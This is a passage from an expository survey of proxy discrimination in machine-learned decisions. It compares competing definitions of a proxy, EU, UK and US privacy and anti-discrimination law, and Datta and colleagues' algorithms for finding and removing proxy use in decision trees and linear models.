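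There is also doubt about whether race can be a cause in such a graph. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, explain that a causal claim about race implies that race can be separated from a person's other attributes, but race is tied to many social factors. Some philosophers reply that the cause is other people's perception of race, while others conclude that causal models of discrimination are misguided. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid part of the problem by intervening on a name instead of race, but they still need arrows from race to decide which variables can be proxies.

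### Where the predictive power comes from

A definition from the US Federal Reserve, which Sharma cites, looks at why a variable predicts the outcome. X is a proxy for Z if the two are associated and X says nothing more about the outcome Y once Z is known:

Pr(Y | X, Z) = Pr(Y | Z).

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, give a similar but looser definition. They call a neutral practice proxy discrimination if it disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because of that harm.

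Their strongest example is a life insurer that uses a model to set premiums and charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Members are relatively likely to have a family connection to those cancers. Membership is a proxy for genetic information because it would probably stop predicting claims if the model also included each applicant's genetic risk. It is not a proxy for race, even if most of the people who pay more are Black, because it would probably predict claims as well as before if the model included race instead. A measure of association could not make this distinction, since membership is associated with both race and genetic risk. By the same reasoning, the sickle cell test is not a proxy for race, because it would still predict the disease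 in a model that included race.

Several variables can act together as proxies. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, imagines a bank that predicts default from surname changes and the number of joint accounts, each of which explains half of the variation. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both variables lose all their predictive power.

Real variables are rarely so clear. In the earlier insurance example, the weight on sports cars fell from 5 to 2 when sex was added to the model. The sports car variable still has an effect of its own, so it is not a proxy under the Federal Reserve's definition. It is a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, because three-fifths of its original weight came from its link with sex. The magazine subscription has no effect of its own, so it is a proxy under both definitions.

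In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2025) argues that Prince and Schwarcz cannot explain why postcode seems to be a proxy for race in lending, because postcode would still predict repayment in a model that included race. She takes them to require that a proxy's predictive power come only from the protected trait. The Federal Reserve's condition does require this, so her objection works against it. But Prince and Schwarcz wrote "at least in part", so postcode can be a proxy under their definition if adding race reduces its weight. Adding race will slightly change the weights of many inputs, however, so under this looser wording someone again has to decide how much change is enough.

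Sharma objects that, under the Federal Reserve's definition, whether a variable is a proxy depends on what is being predicted. In the school's model, study time has its own effect on grades, so it is not a proxy for drinking. If the school used study time to choose whom to send on an alcohol-awareness course, it would be relying only on the link with drinking. This dependence on the task seems right for judging a particular model, since the school's two uses of study time are very different, though it is inconvenient for a lender that wants one list of forbidden variables for all its models. Sharma's other objection is harder to answer. A variable with any predictive power of its own is not a proxy under this definition, however strongly it is associated with the protected trait.

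The usual way to apply the test is to train a model with and without the protected attribute and compare the weights. Tschantz points out that this can go wrong when two variables carry the same information. Ridge regression, a common method that spreads weight across correlated inputs, can give two identical variables a weight of 0.5 each, but give either one a weight of 1 when the other is left out. An auditor will then conclude that whichever variable they start with is a proxy for the other.

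### Explaining one person's decision

A variable may reveal protected information about one person but not another, and Sonna and Grastien's definition of a proxy allows for this. They start with background knowledge, a set of logical rules that every real person satisfies. They use "context" to mean a condition that mentions neither the variable nor the protected attribute. The variable is a proxy for the attribute if, in some context, one of its values makes the attribute certain and the context alone does not. At least one real person must fit that context and have that value.

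In the German credit data described earlier, being single does not by itself reveal an applicant's sex, but among applicants who want a car, anyone single must be a man. Marital status is therefore a proxy for sex in that group, though the rule does not apply to someone borrowing to buy furniture.

Sonna and Grastien apply this to an applicant they call Yahya, whom the model rates as a good credit risk. One sufficient explanation consists of his age, his savings, his single status, the duration of his last credit and his wish to buy a car. Sex does not appear in it, but the only real applicants who fit it are men, so they treat the explanation as a factor of proxy discrimination. The method finds combinations of variables without a threshold for association, and it gives the applicant a reason that he or a regulator could dispute.

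The definition is weak because it requires certainty. One single woman with a car loan would be enough to break the rule about Yahya. In the Adult census data, three people labelled "wife" are not female, so "wife" would be a proxy for being female only in a context that excluded them. The definition can also be too broad. A context can be very narrow, and if the rules come from a dataset, some will hold only because few people in it fit the context. The rule about Yahya would fail outside the German credit data, because single women do buy cars.

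Sonna and Grastien do not assume that every decision of this kind is unfair. They propose checking whether a woman with the same "aptitude" as a man, such as the same ability to repay, would get the same result, even if different facts in her record show that aptitude. The check requires a mapping between the explanations for men and those for women, which they assume exists. Constructing it for a real lender would take most of the effort.

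### Intention, history and meaning

Lawyers originally thought of proxy discrimination as deliberate. The standard example is redlining, in which US financial firms refused to serve mostly Black areas so that they could discriminate covertly. On an intentional account, a variable is a proxy only if someone chose it because of its link with the protected trait. Hellman finds this account in US constitutional law and connects it to the view that discriminating because of race means taking race as one's reason. On that view, a lender who uses postcodes for some other reason does not discriminate because of race, whatever the effect.

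Defining proxy discrimination by intent explains what was wrong with redlining, but it would exclude almost every machine-learned model. An algorithm that finds a correlation between postcode and repayment has no reasons in the relevant sense, and its operator may not know that postcode is linked with race. Tschantz sees no philosophical objection to attributing intentions to machines, and researchers have proposed formal definitions. He also notes that many writers distinguish intentional from unintentional proxy discrimination, which suggests they think intent makes it worse but is not required.

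The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson offers a different theory in *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025), whose subtitle is "proxies aren't intentional; they're intentional". In philosophy, a thought or a word is intentional if it is about something, and Johnson asks what makes a variable meaningfully about a protected class. According to Hellman, Johnson's answer is that a variable is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against that class. For example, postcode is a proxy for race if past discrimination explains where Black borrowers live. Johnson does not require a current correlation, and thinks the usual focus on correlation is a mistake.

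Hellman offers the Facebook group as a counterexample. People with a genetic risk would want to share their experiences even in a society that had never discriminated against them, so on this theory the group would not be a proxy. She also questions how Johnson chooses between theories. Johnson assumes that if a case feels morally dubious, the variable probably has a meaningful link to the protected class. Hellman replies that such feelings may instead be about whether the law should restrict the variable.

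That reply leads to Hellman's own argument, which has five steps:

1. "Proxy" can describe a statistical, a historical or an intentional relationship. Each matches how some people use the word, and there is no good way to choose between them as descriptions.
2. People who argue about proxies mainly want to know whether treating people differently because of the variable should count as treating them differently because of the protected trait. If it should, Hellman calls the variable a normative proxy.
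3. Whether one thing should stand in for another depends on the context. Suppose a club lets its president choose who votes on behalf of an absent member. The rules make that person a proxy, but a vote should express the member's own will, so the person should not count as one.
4. For discrimination, the answer therefore depends on what discrimination is and on why some traits are protected.
5. People disagree about both questions, so they also disagree about proxies.

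A normative proxy is not always wrong to use, but its use needs the same strong justification as use of the protected trait.

Hellman then gives her own answers, which she defends elsewhere. She thinks discrimination depends on what caused a decision. If an employer unconsciously marks down a Black applicant, race caused the decision even though the employer did not take it as a reason. She thinks race and sex are protected because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them. On her account, a variable is a normative proxy if the protected trait affects the outcome through it and using it expresses something similar to using the trait itself. Her clearest example is a hiring system that downgrades graduates of Wellesley. Most people know Wellesley is a women's college, so excluding its graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women.

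Her approach also helps when it is unclear whether a variable stands in for a trait or is part of it. An employer who refuses to hire wheelchair users might be using a proxy for disability or acting on disability itself. The philosopher Lily Hu argues that some of the social facts that correlate with being Black are part of what it is to be Black. If such a variable is at least a normative proxy, the employer or lender needs the same justification either way.

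The test of meaning is harder to apply to a machine-learned score. Unscented lotion does not mean pregnancy to most people, so the test might permit the use of the products behind Target's score, and the problem gets worse as models combine more inputs, and stranger ones. But Hellman offers her answer only for discrimination. By her third step, a theory of proxies for use privacy would have to start from what privacy protects, and it might not require a shared social meaning.

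### The three cases compared

Hellman discusses postcode and first-generation students herself. The other verdicts in the table come from applying each definition to the cases as described.

| Account | Postcode in lending | Study time and drinking | First-generation preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association and influence (Datta and colleagues) | Yes, above the thresholds | Yes, above the thresholds | Yes, above the thresholds |
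| Causal graph (Kilbertus and colleagues) | Yes, if labelled a proxy | Only if drinking reduces study, and if labelled a proxy | Yes, if labelled a proxy |
| Predictive power from Z only (Federal Reserve) | No | No | Does not fit, as the university is not predicting anything |
| Usefulness partly from Z (Prince and Schwarcz) | Probably | Possibly | Yes |
| Logical explanation (Sonna and Grastien) | Only where other facts make race certain | Only where other facts make drinking certain | Only where other facts make race certain |
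| Intention | No, unless the lender chose it to exclude a group | No | Yes |
| History (Johnson) | Yes | No | Probably |
| Meaning (Hellman) | Plausibly | Outside its scope | No |

Datta and colleagues' definition can flag all three cases, but a human judge must then decide each one. The other accounts are more useful as reasons the judge might give than as replacements for the search. Tschantz's survey supports this view. He finds no set of conditions that is clearly necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination, and thinks the term fits better when more of the conditions hold and when they hold more strongly. He warns that any attempt to define proxy discrimination precisely and eliminate it will either use an artificially narrow definition or forbid almost all classification.

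The accounts disagree about postcode because it carries several kinds of information at once. Hellman considers it a stronger case than first-generation status and a weaker one than Wellesley, because people associate lending exclusions by area with racial discrimination. For Johnson, the history itself would be enough, even if everyone had forgotten it.

Whether study time is a proxy for drinking depends on facts that the school probably does not have. If drinking leaves students less able to study, study time is one of its effects and can be a proxy in a causal graph. If unhappiness instead makes some students both drink more and study less, study time cannot be a proxy, however strongly it is associated with drinking. The school could also declare study time a resolving variable, since a lack of study is one of the best reasons to expect poor grades. For Prince and Schwarcz, it matters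 whether drinking also lowers grades in other ways, such as through missed lessons. If it does, a model without information about drinking will give study time some extra weight because of those other effects.

The university's preference is a proxy on the intentional account because the university adopted it to change the racial mix of its students. Hellman gives that motive no special weight. She thinks selecting people by first-generation status is much less likely to demean anyone than selecting them by race. A second university could adopt the same rule only to help students who lack family advice about college, and it would admit the same applicants. Only the first university would be using a proxy on the intentional account and on Prince and Schwarcz's, but an auditor with only the rule and the applicants' data could not tell the two universities apart.

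## Which proxy uses are forbidden: human judgement and law

Someone who knew why each university adopted its first-generation preference might accept one and reject the other. Under Datta and colleagues' theory, a person makes that decision, though legislators and courts have already settled parts of it.

### Why a person decides

Formally, the judge is a function O that takes a witness and returns "true" if the use is appropriate and "false" otherwise. A computer can find witnesses from the program's text and a dataset, but it cannot work out O from those two sources because they do not show what the decision is for, who gains or loses by it, or what people expected when they gave their data.

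O receives only the witness, but nobody could judge the expression "income ≤ 33315" without knowing what the program decides. A bank could use that expression to set credit limits, and a hospital could use it to rank patients for treatment. Few people would judge the two uses the same way, so in practice each application needs its own O.

### Three simulated cases

Datta and colleagues acted as the judge themselves. In one case, a company advertises contraceptives to women. Some religions ban contraception, so religion helps to predict who will buy, but a woman may object if the company selects her by her religion. Datta and colleagues used a 1987 survey of Indonesian women to train a decision tree that predicts whether a woman uses no contraception, a short-term method or a long-term one. The company would advertise to women in the short-term group. The tree could use facts like age, education,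 income and number of children, but not whether a woman was Muslim.

The search found an expression that predicts that women under 31 with below-average education and fewer than four children use no contraception. It was among the most influential expressions in the tree and closely associated with religion. The education test alone was even more strongly associated with religion and had almost as much influence. Datta and colleagues call this use potentially concerning because the purpose is advertising. Another judge could disagree, since education may affect contraceptive use for reasons unrelated to religion, such as knowledge of the available methods.

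In the school example, the model predicts whose grades will suffer so that an adviser can step in. The protected information is alcohol use. A decision tree trained on about 700 records from Portuguese public schools predicted that students would fail a class if they studied for at most five hours a week and their fathers had below-average education. Study time alone was more influential than the two conditions combined and almost as closely associated with drinking. Datta and colleagues accept this use because study time is clearly relevant to grades. They say they might have objected if the father's education alone had been the proxy, because the school would then have inferred a student's behaviour from family history.

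The third case is a credit card company that must not use health information to target its advertisements. Datta and colleagues used a survey of roughly 10,000 families to train two models, one to identify people with student loans and the other to identify people who already had credit cards. In the student loan model, the search flagged a part of the tree that gave negative results to people with more children, which they thought might be inappropriate. In the credit card model, it flagged the income test quoted above, which they considered justifiable.

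Their reason for doubting the use of family size has little to do with health. They point out that people with more children lose out, which would be true even if family size and health were unrelated. The search for health proxies drew attention to a questionable decision, but the judge then considered its fairness to large families instead of its use of a proxy for health. The same confusion could lead a compliance team to clear a proxy for health because it seems fair to large families.

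### Does this leave the hardest question unanswered?

A critic could say that the theory automates the easy part. Statisticians can already measure association and influence, but people deeply disagree about which uses are wrong. Hellman's work strengthens this objection. Whether postcode should count as race may depend on what makes discrimination wrong. If so, a theory that assumes a reliable judge has assumed the answer to the main question.

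One argument for the theory is that a witness makes the question much more specific. A school's staff would struggle to say whether a model respects students' privacy, but they could usefully discuss whether to offer help to students who study very little, given that those students are more likely to drink. Separating study time from the father's education also allowed Datta and colleagues to accept one and express doubts about the other. A witness also ensures that reviewers who disagree are judging the same line of the program.

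This defence depends on witnesses that people can understand. The witnesses in the case studies were mostly short, and Datta and colleagues expect that more complex models will need extra methods to explain them. Even a clear witness may not settle whether a use should be forbidden. The education test in the contraception model is as easy to read as the study-time test, yet Datta and colleagues could only call it potentially concerning.

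Reviewers therefore need norms from elsewhere, and Datta and colleagues expect them to follow legal requirements as well as ethical ones. (Yeom and colleagues later built one legal exception into the search itself, as an "exempt" variable.)

### When privacy law protects an inference

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including data about ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The main question for proxies is whether this protection also covers data that only suggest one of these facts.

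The Court of Justice of the EU gave a broad answer in a Lithuanian case, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). Heads of publicly funded bodies had to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online. The declarations named spouses and partners, so readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation.

The court held that data that can indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation belong to a special category under the GDPR. The regulation's wording left room to exclude such data, since it refers to data "revealing" religion or political opinions but to data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, which suggests a more direct link. The court rejected that distinction because the GDPR itself defines health data as data that "reveal" something about a person's health, and because a narrow reading would weaken the protection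 the categories are meant to provide.

Two years later, the court applied this reasoning to shopping. A German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued because customers had not given explicit consent to the use of their health data. The court ruled that a customer's name, address and order are health data even if the medicine needs no prescription, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024). A "certain degree of probability" that the medicine is for the customer is enough, even though the customer may be buying for someone else. The ruling went against the opinion of the court's Advocate General, according to Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision*.

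Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription medicines and the GDPR* explains that the information must still have a link "of sufficient certainty" to a person and allow conclusions about that person's health. The company's purpose and the accuracy of the information do not matter. In proxy terms, this is a test of one-way association with no stated threshold. Influence is irrelevant, so a shop needs an exception even if it stores the orders without ever basing a decision on them.

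Under these rulings, Target's pregnancy score would very probably be health data, even if three in four of its flags were wrong. A single purchase of unscented lotion probably would not be. A customer's full purchase history is harder to classify, because it can reveal a pregnancy, but only to someone who has a formula like Pole's.

In 2025, the European Commission considered a much narrower rule in a leaked draft of the "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. The draft would have covered only data that "directly revealed" a sensitive fact, according to a lawyer's assessment in IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that a record of visits to a health clinic would have lost its special protection, while a statement such as "I am Muslim" would have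 kept it.

The Commission left this change out of the proposal it published on 19 November 2025 (Brandstätter 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). The next day Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The rest of the package was still under negotiation in late 2026. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed on their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next step is negotiation with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A 17 November headline on the German news site netzpolitik.org still called the GDPR changes "planned" (topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*). One proposal would create an exception for sensitive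 data that ends up in AI training sets (ztfr.eu, *The Digital Omnibus and AI*). Until the EU adopts a change, the court's broad reading of the special categories applies.

Under the GDPR, a company can often use special categories of data if it gets explicit consent. The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter about advertising. Article 26(3) forbids online platforms to target advertisements through profiling that uses these categories, even with consent. If the court's broad reading applies here too, a social network could not use a pregnancy score to choose who sees advertisements for cribs. But the ban covers only platforms that publish content for their users, so a shop could still mail booklets to its own customers. The contraceptive advertiser might also fall outside the ban, because a woman's education is unlikely to reveal her religion with enough certainty.

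Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers information that a company derives from non-health data to link a consumer with a health condition, "such as proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data". The state attorney general's guidance gives a retailer's pregnancy score as an example. Under the Act, inferring health data counts as collecting it, and a company generally needs consent to collect more health data than it needs to provide a product or service the consumer asked for.

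Under this Act, a record of lotion purchases is ordinary data until a company uses it to identify someone's health status. This test is closer to use privacy than the European one because it depends on what the company does with the data. But it may not cover a model trained only to predict sales of nappies, which could contain a strong proxy for pregnancy even if nobody had processed the purchases to find out who was pregnant.

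### Direct discrimination in the EU and the UK

Under European discrimination law, relying on a criterion that is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic can be direct discrimination, which removes most of the judge's discretion.

Courts often decide whether a link is inextricable by asking whether the criterion would have applied to the person "but for" the protected characteristic. A pregnant woman would not be pregnant but for her sex, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that a decision based on pregnancy discriminates directly on grounds of sex. Weerts and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a credit score that uses marital status in a country where same-sex couples cannot marry.

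The criterion must also have had a significant influence on the outcome, although it need not be the main cause. Asking whether the outcome would have occurred "but for" the criterion can mislead. Weerts and colleagues imagine a woman who works at a women-only gym and loses her job for stealing from a bag in the changing room. She could not have entered the room if she were a man, but the employer dismissed her for theft. In a UK case, a manager dismissed a female employee after their relationship ended. She argued that this would not have happened but for her sex, but the tribunal found that she was dismissed because the relationship had broken down.

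These two requirements resemble Datta and colleagues' association and influence. However, the link needs to hold in only one direction and must be almost certain, and courts have set no numerical threshold for influence. A lower score from a model could by itself count as worse treatment.

Once a claimant has shown both, a company generally cannot defend the criterion by proving that it predicts well. In the 2011 case on insurance premiums, sex was useful for predicting claims, and the court still ruled against its use. The law does not require an intention to discriminate either. (Age is the main exception, because employers can sometimes justify direct discrimination on that ground.)

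Most proxies have a weaker link to the protected characteristic and fall under indirect discrimination, where a company can justify a criterion as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A ride-hailing company might argue that a face recognition system is the only feasible way to keep passengers safe, even if it makes more errors for some groups. A court must then make much the same kind of judgement that Datta and colleagues leave to an oracle.

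Weerts and colleagues intend their framework to help claimants and developers find warning signs, and they stress that a model that passes may still be unlawful. A person can also discriminate directly if a protected characteristic affects their thinking, even unconsciously, but courts have no clear test for applying that idea to a machine.

Claimants may also be unable to find out which criteria a system uses. *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025), a report for the Council of Europe, describes how French campaigners asked for details of a system that assigns risk scores to families receiving benefits. The agency released redacted lists of variables, and source code for earlier models but not the current one, which is not enough for an outsider to identify a witness.

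### Intent and impact in the United States

Disparate treatment, the US counterpart of direct discrimination, usually requires proof of intent when the criterion is neutral on its face. In *Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs. At the time, 97.7% of veterans were men, according to Hellman. The court upheld the law on the ground that the state had adopted it only "in spite of" its effect on women, not "because of" it. The UK test of exact correspondence would not have helped the women either, since the preference also disadvantaged every man who was not a veteran.

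Courts can sometimes infer intent from the choice of proxy. Fagan cites a Supreme Court remark that a tax on wearing yarmulkes "is a tax on Jews". If only one group engages in an activity and there is no sensible reason to penalise that activity, a court can readily presume that the group was the target.

This reasoning is hard to apply to a model that has found its own correlations. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software. He was rejected every time, sometimes by email at two in the morning. He sued Workday, alleging that its algorithm filtered out applicants like him. Swisher reports in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* that the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but that his disparate impact claims are still pending. Swisher argues that tests of intent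 are almost useless for algorithms, though the people who build or deploy the algorithms may intend to discriminate.

In a US Justice Department memorandum of 29 July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi advised organisations that receive federal funds about neutral criteria such as "lived experience" and geographic targeting. Under the memorandum, as Hellman quotes it, these criteria are unlawful if they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and are designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people on those grounds. On this reading, it would be unlawful for a university to prefer first-generation students in order to change its racial mix, but not in order to help students without family advice. The rule would not cover a lender whose model had come to rely on postcode without anyone intending it.

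The memorandum gives the government's view of the law, and courts may not agree. In its 2023 decision against race-based admissions, the Supreme Court said that universities may not do indirectly what they cannot do directly. Fagan concludes that universities may still recruit on neutral factors that correlate with race, such as family income. Also in 2023, a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia high school's neutral admissions policy, which the school board had adopted partly to increase diversity. The Supreme Court later declined to review that decision.

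In Fagan's main example, the bank's two predictors of default, surname changes and joint accounts, work only because they reveal marital status. US law forbids lenders to refuse credit because of marital status. But the official commentary on the credit rules, as Fagan described it in April 2025, allows lenders to ask for credit-related information that may indirectly disclose marital status. Under disparate impact, which does not require intent, the bank's use of the two variables could still be unlawful if it harmed a protected group and the bank could reasonably meet the same business need in a less harmful way.

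The commentary also discusses requiring a minimum income for an overdraft. Such a requirement may exclude more women and minority applicants, but it is probably lawful if income can be shown to relate to creditworthiness. Datta and colleagues accepted the use of income in their credit card example for a similar reason.

The federal government has been withdrawing its support for disparate-impact liability. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give its enforcement a low priority, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from its credit rules. Anyone assessing a lender's model therefore needs to check which version of those rules is in force. In employment law, disparate impact is part of the statute, so removing it would take an act of Congress.

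| Type of claim | What a claimant has to show | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination by proxy (EU and UK) | An almost certain link to the protected characteristic, and significant influence | Generally none |
| Indirect discrimination (EU and UK) | A particular disadvantage for a protected group | A proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim |
| Disparate treatment by proxy (US) | Intent to treat people differently on a protected ground | Very limited |
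| Disparate impact (US, where it applies) | A disproportionate effect on a protected group | A business need with no less discriminatory alternative |

Even where disparate impact applies, a claimant may have to identify the practice that caused the difference. Swisher points out that this is often unrealistic when a model combines a hundred features. He proposes that lawmakers presume discrimination whenever the mutual information between a model's classifications and a protected trait exceeds a set threshold. He compares this to the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, under which a practice is suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's.

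The two measures can rank employers in opposite orders. Suppose half of all applicants are women. An employer that hires 10% of men and 5% of women fails the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.5, but the mutual information is only 0.007 bits. Another employer that invites 90% of men and 75% of women to interview passes the rule, with a ratio of 0.83, although the mutual information is about four times higher, at 0.029 bits. No single threshold for mutual information could flag the first employer and clear the second. Swisher's test also uses only the final classification, so it would miss the masked retailer, whose advertisements were unrelated to pregnancy overall.

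### Can lists of sensitive facts survive inference?

Most of these laws begin with a list of protected facts. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, calls this approach a dead end for privacy law because machine learning can infer sensitive facts from most ordinary data. A law that protects any data permitting such inferences would have to treat nearly all personal data as sensitive, while a narrower law would let companies avoid the rules by using proxies. Solove also considers the categories arbitrary, and argues that lawmakers should regulate the use of data according to the harm it causes or risks.

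The C-21/23 ruling shows why he is worried. If an order for a non-prescription medicine is health data, it is hard to say where the category ends. The requirement of sufficient certainty keeps the category from covering everything, but it adds another threshold that nobody has defined.

Regulating by harm is difficult too, because harm can be hard to predict and measure. A company can more easily check whether it holds data about religion than predict how an advertisement might harm someone. Target's customers objected to being selected by their likely pregnancy, even though they received just a booklet of coupons. A regulator who looked only for financial or physical harm might find nothing wrong.

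Use privacy combines parts of each approach. It keeps a list of protected facts but does not treat all data that predict them as sensitive. A shop, for example, may hold a full purchase history and use it to order stock. Use privacy restricts only proxy use, and the judge can then consider the harm. This answers Solove's complaint that the categories would expand to cover everything, but not his complaint that they are arbitrary, because someone still has to choose the list.

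A list of protected characteristics can also be too short. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, warns that AI systems can sort people into new classes that do not correlate with any protected characteristic. Most discrimination statutes would not apply to this sorting, even if it were unfair or reinforced social inequality. A search for proxy use would also miss it, because the search needs a protected fact to compare each computation with. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests considering separate rules for each sector, since sectors such as insurance and policing involve different values.

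### Does restricting inputs help?

In *The Input Fallacy*, the legal scholar Talia Gillis (2022) criticises US lending regulators for traditionally focusing on what goes into a credit decision. Regulators may forbid lenders to use protected characteristics, exclude close proxies as well, or allow only approved inputs. Gillis simulated algorithmic loan pricing with mortgage data and found that such restrictions did not reliably prevent price differences between racial groups. The remaining inputs still contained information about race, and some of the differences came from unequal incomes and wealth. She recommends that regulators test a lender's pricing on a set of borrowers and examine the results.

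The Facebook and car insurance examples support much of this argument. Restricting inputs narrowed the hypothetical insurer's price gap, but nobody could have predicted by how much from the list of permitted variables.

Gillis's criticism applies less directly to restrictions on proxy use, because these restrictions concern what a model computes from its inputs. A lender could keep postcode in its data and still have to remove a calculation that stands in for race. Testing only results would also miss the masked retailer.

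The choice depends partly on the rule's purpose. Lawmakers who want to reduce price differences between groups have to measure prices, and forbidding certain inputs is a poor substitute. But if the aim is to stop companies from acting on someone's religion or pregnancy, equal results do not prove compliance. EU law on direct discrimination likewise depends on the grounds for a decision. In the United States, Gillis's proposal also needs a legal basis for acting on unequal results, and disparate impact is the most obvious one. Regulators who abandon it may have little left to enforce except rules about intent and inputs.

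## Finding and removing proxy use in trees and linear models

To enforce a restriction on proxy use, an auditor has to find the calculations in a model that stand in for protected information, and the operator has to remove the ones a judge rejects. In 2017, Datta and colleagues published algorithms for both tasks that work on decision trees, random forests (which combine the results of many trees), rule lists and linear models. These made up a significant share of the models that organisations then used on personal data. A year later, Yeom and colleagues published a much faster way to find proxies in linear regression models.

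### Searching a program for witnesses

The auditor first rewrites the model as one expression made of numbers, inputs, arithmetic, comparisons and "if, then, else". Each split in a decision tree becomes an "if". A linear classifier, which outputs yes when a weighted sum is high enough, becomes a single "if" with the sum in its condition. A forest becomes a sum of trees.

The algorithm then does the following for every part of the expression:

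1. It finds all the places where the part occurs. If there are several, it considers every combination of them.
2. It computes the part's result for everyone in the dataset and measures the association d between those results and the protected information.
3. It measures the part's influence by swapping its results between random people, as in the definition.
4. If association is at least ε and influence is at least δ, it adds the part to a list of witnesses.

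The masked retailer from the earlier example shows why the combinations matter. Let T be the test "bought vitamins or lotion". If the customer reads advertisements, the program selects the baby advertisement when T is true and the other one when T is false. If the customer does not read advertisements, it does the reverse, so T occurs twice in the program.

| Part | Association with pregnancy | Influence |
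|---|---|---|
| Whole program | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Reads advertisements" | 0 | 0.5 |
| The purchase record, in both places | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| T, for readers only | 1 | 0.25 |
| T, for non-readers only | 1 | 0.25 |
| T, in both places | 1 | 0.5 |

With ε at 0.6 and δ at 0.3, the only witness is T in both places, so a search that tried one place at a time would find nothing.

Datta and colleagues prove that the search is sound (every witness it lists meets both thresholds) and complete (it lists every part that meets them). Both guarantees apply only to proxy use as defined, and the companion paper acknowledges that the definition is incomplete. The search can still miss a proxy that someone scatters across many differently written parts.

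The guarantees also assume that the auditor knows the exact distribution of people's data, but in practice the auditor has only a sample. If a real association is missing from the sample, the search returns no witness, so nothing prompts anyone to look. The opposite error does less damage because the judge can dismiss a witness based on an association that exists only in the sample. Sonna and Grastien's logical method depends similarly on its inputs. They prove that it finds no proxies if the background rules never mention the protected attribute.

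Another limit of step 2 is that the algorithm measures association across everyone in the dataset, including people whose cases never reach the part of the tree being examined. A test deep in the tree may therefore score low even if it predicts pregnancy very well among the few customers it applies to.

### Why the search can be slow

The cost depends mainly on how many parts there are to check:

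| Model | Number of parts, roughly |
|---|---|
| Decision tree of height h | 2ʰ |
| Linear model with f terms | 2ᶠ |
| Forest of t trees of height h | 2ᵗ × 2ʰ |

In the first row, the number of parts grows exponentially with the tree's height but only in proportion to its size, because a full tree of height h has about 2ʰ splits and leaves. In a linear model, any group of terms counts as a part, so 10 terms give 1,023 parts and 90 terms give about 10²⁷. A forest has the same problem, since any group of its trees counts as a part.

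For each part, association takes one pass through the data. Influence takes longer, because the definition compares every person with every other. The UCI Adult census dataset, which Datta and colleagues used to time the search, has about 48,000 rows and therefore about 2.3 billion pairs. They use several shortcuts:

- If association is below ε, the algorithm can skip the influence calculation.
- If a person's case never reaches a part of the tree, changing that part cannot affect their result, so the algorithm can leave that person out.
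- If a part can only give the answers yes and no, the algorithm can try both answers for each person instead of 48,000 replacements.
- The algorithm can use a random sample of pairs. About 18,400 pairs are enough to estimate influence to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the dataset is.

In timing tests where the algorithm could not skip any influence calculations, the running time grew in proportion to the number of rows for trees and forests, and with the square of that number for logistic regression. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum, which can have a different value for every person, so trying each possible value saves no time.

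### Replacing a part with a constant

When the judge rejects a witness, the repair algorithm replaces a nearby part of the program with a constant, which cannot be associated with anything because it is the same for everyone.

The candidates for replacement are the witness itself and the smaller parts inside it. If the witness is the condition of an "if", the candidates also include the two branches, because a condition stops mattering when both branches lead to the same result. For each candidate, the algorithm finds the constant that would keep the model most accurate. In a decision tree, this is the most common correct answer among the training records that reach that point. The algorithm then checks whether the replacement would bring the witness's association or influence down to the threshold. It makes the replacement that passes this check and reduces accuracy the least, then searches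 the new program from the beginning.

This process always ends, because every replacement makes the program smaller and replacing the whole witness always works. The final program has no witness that the judge would reject at the chosen thresholds. In the worst case, with a strict judge and low thresholds, the final program could be a single constant that gives everyone the same answer.

If an operator deletes inputs and retrains the model, the learning algorithm may find substitutes for them. Repair avoids this risk because it involves no retraining. It also doesn't require the auditor to know how the operator trained the model.

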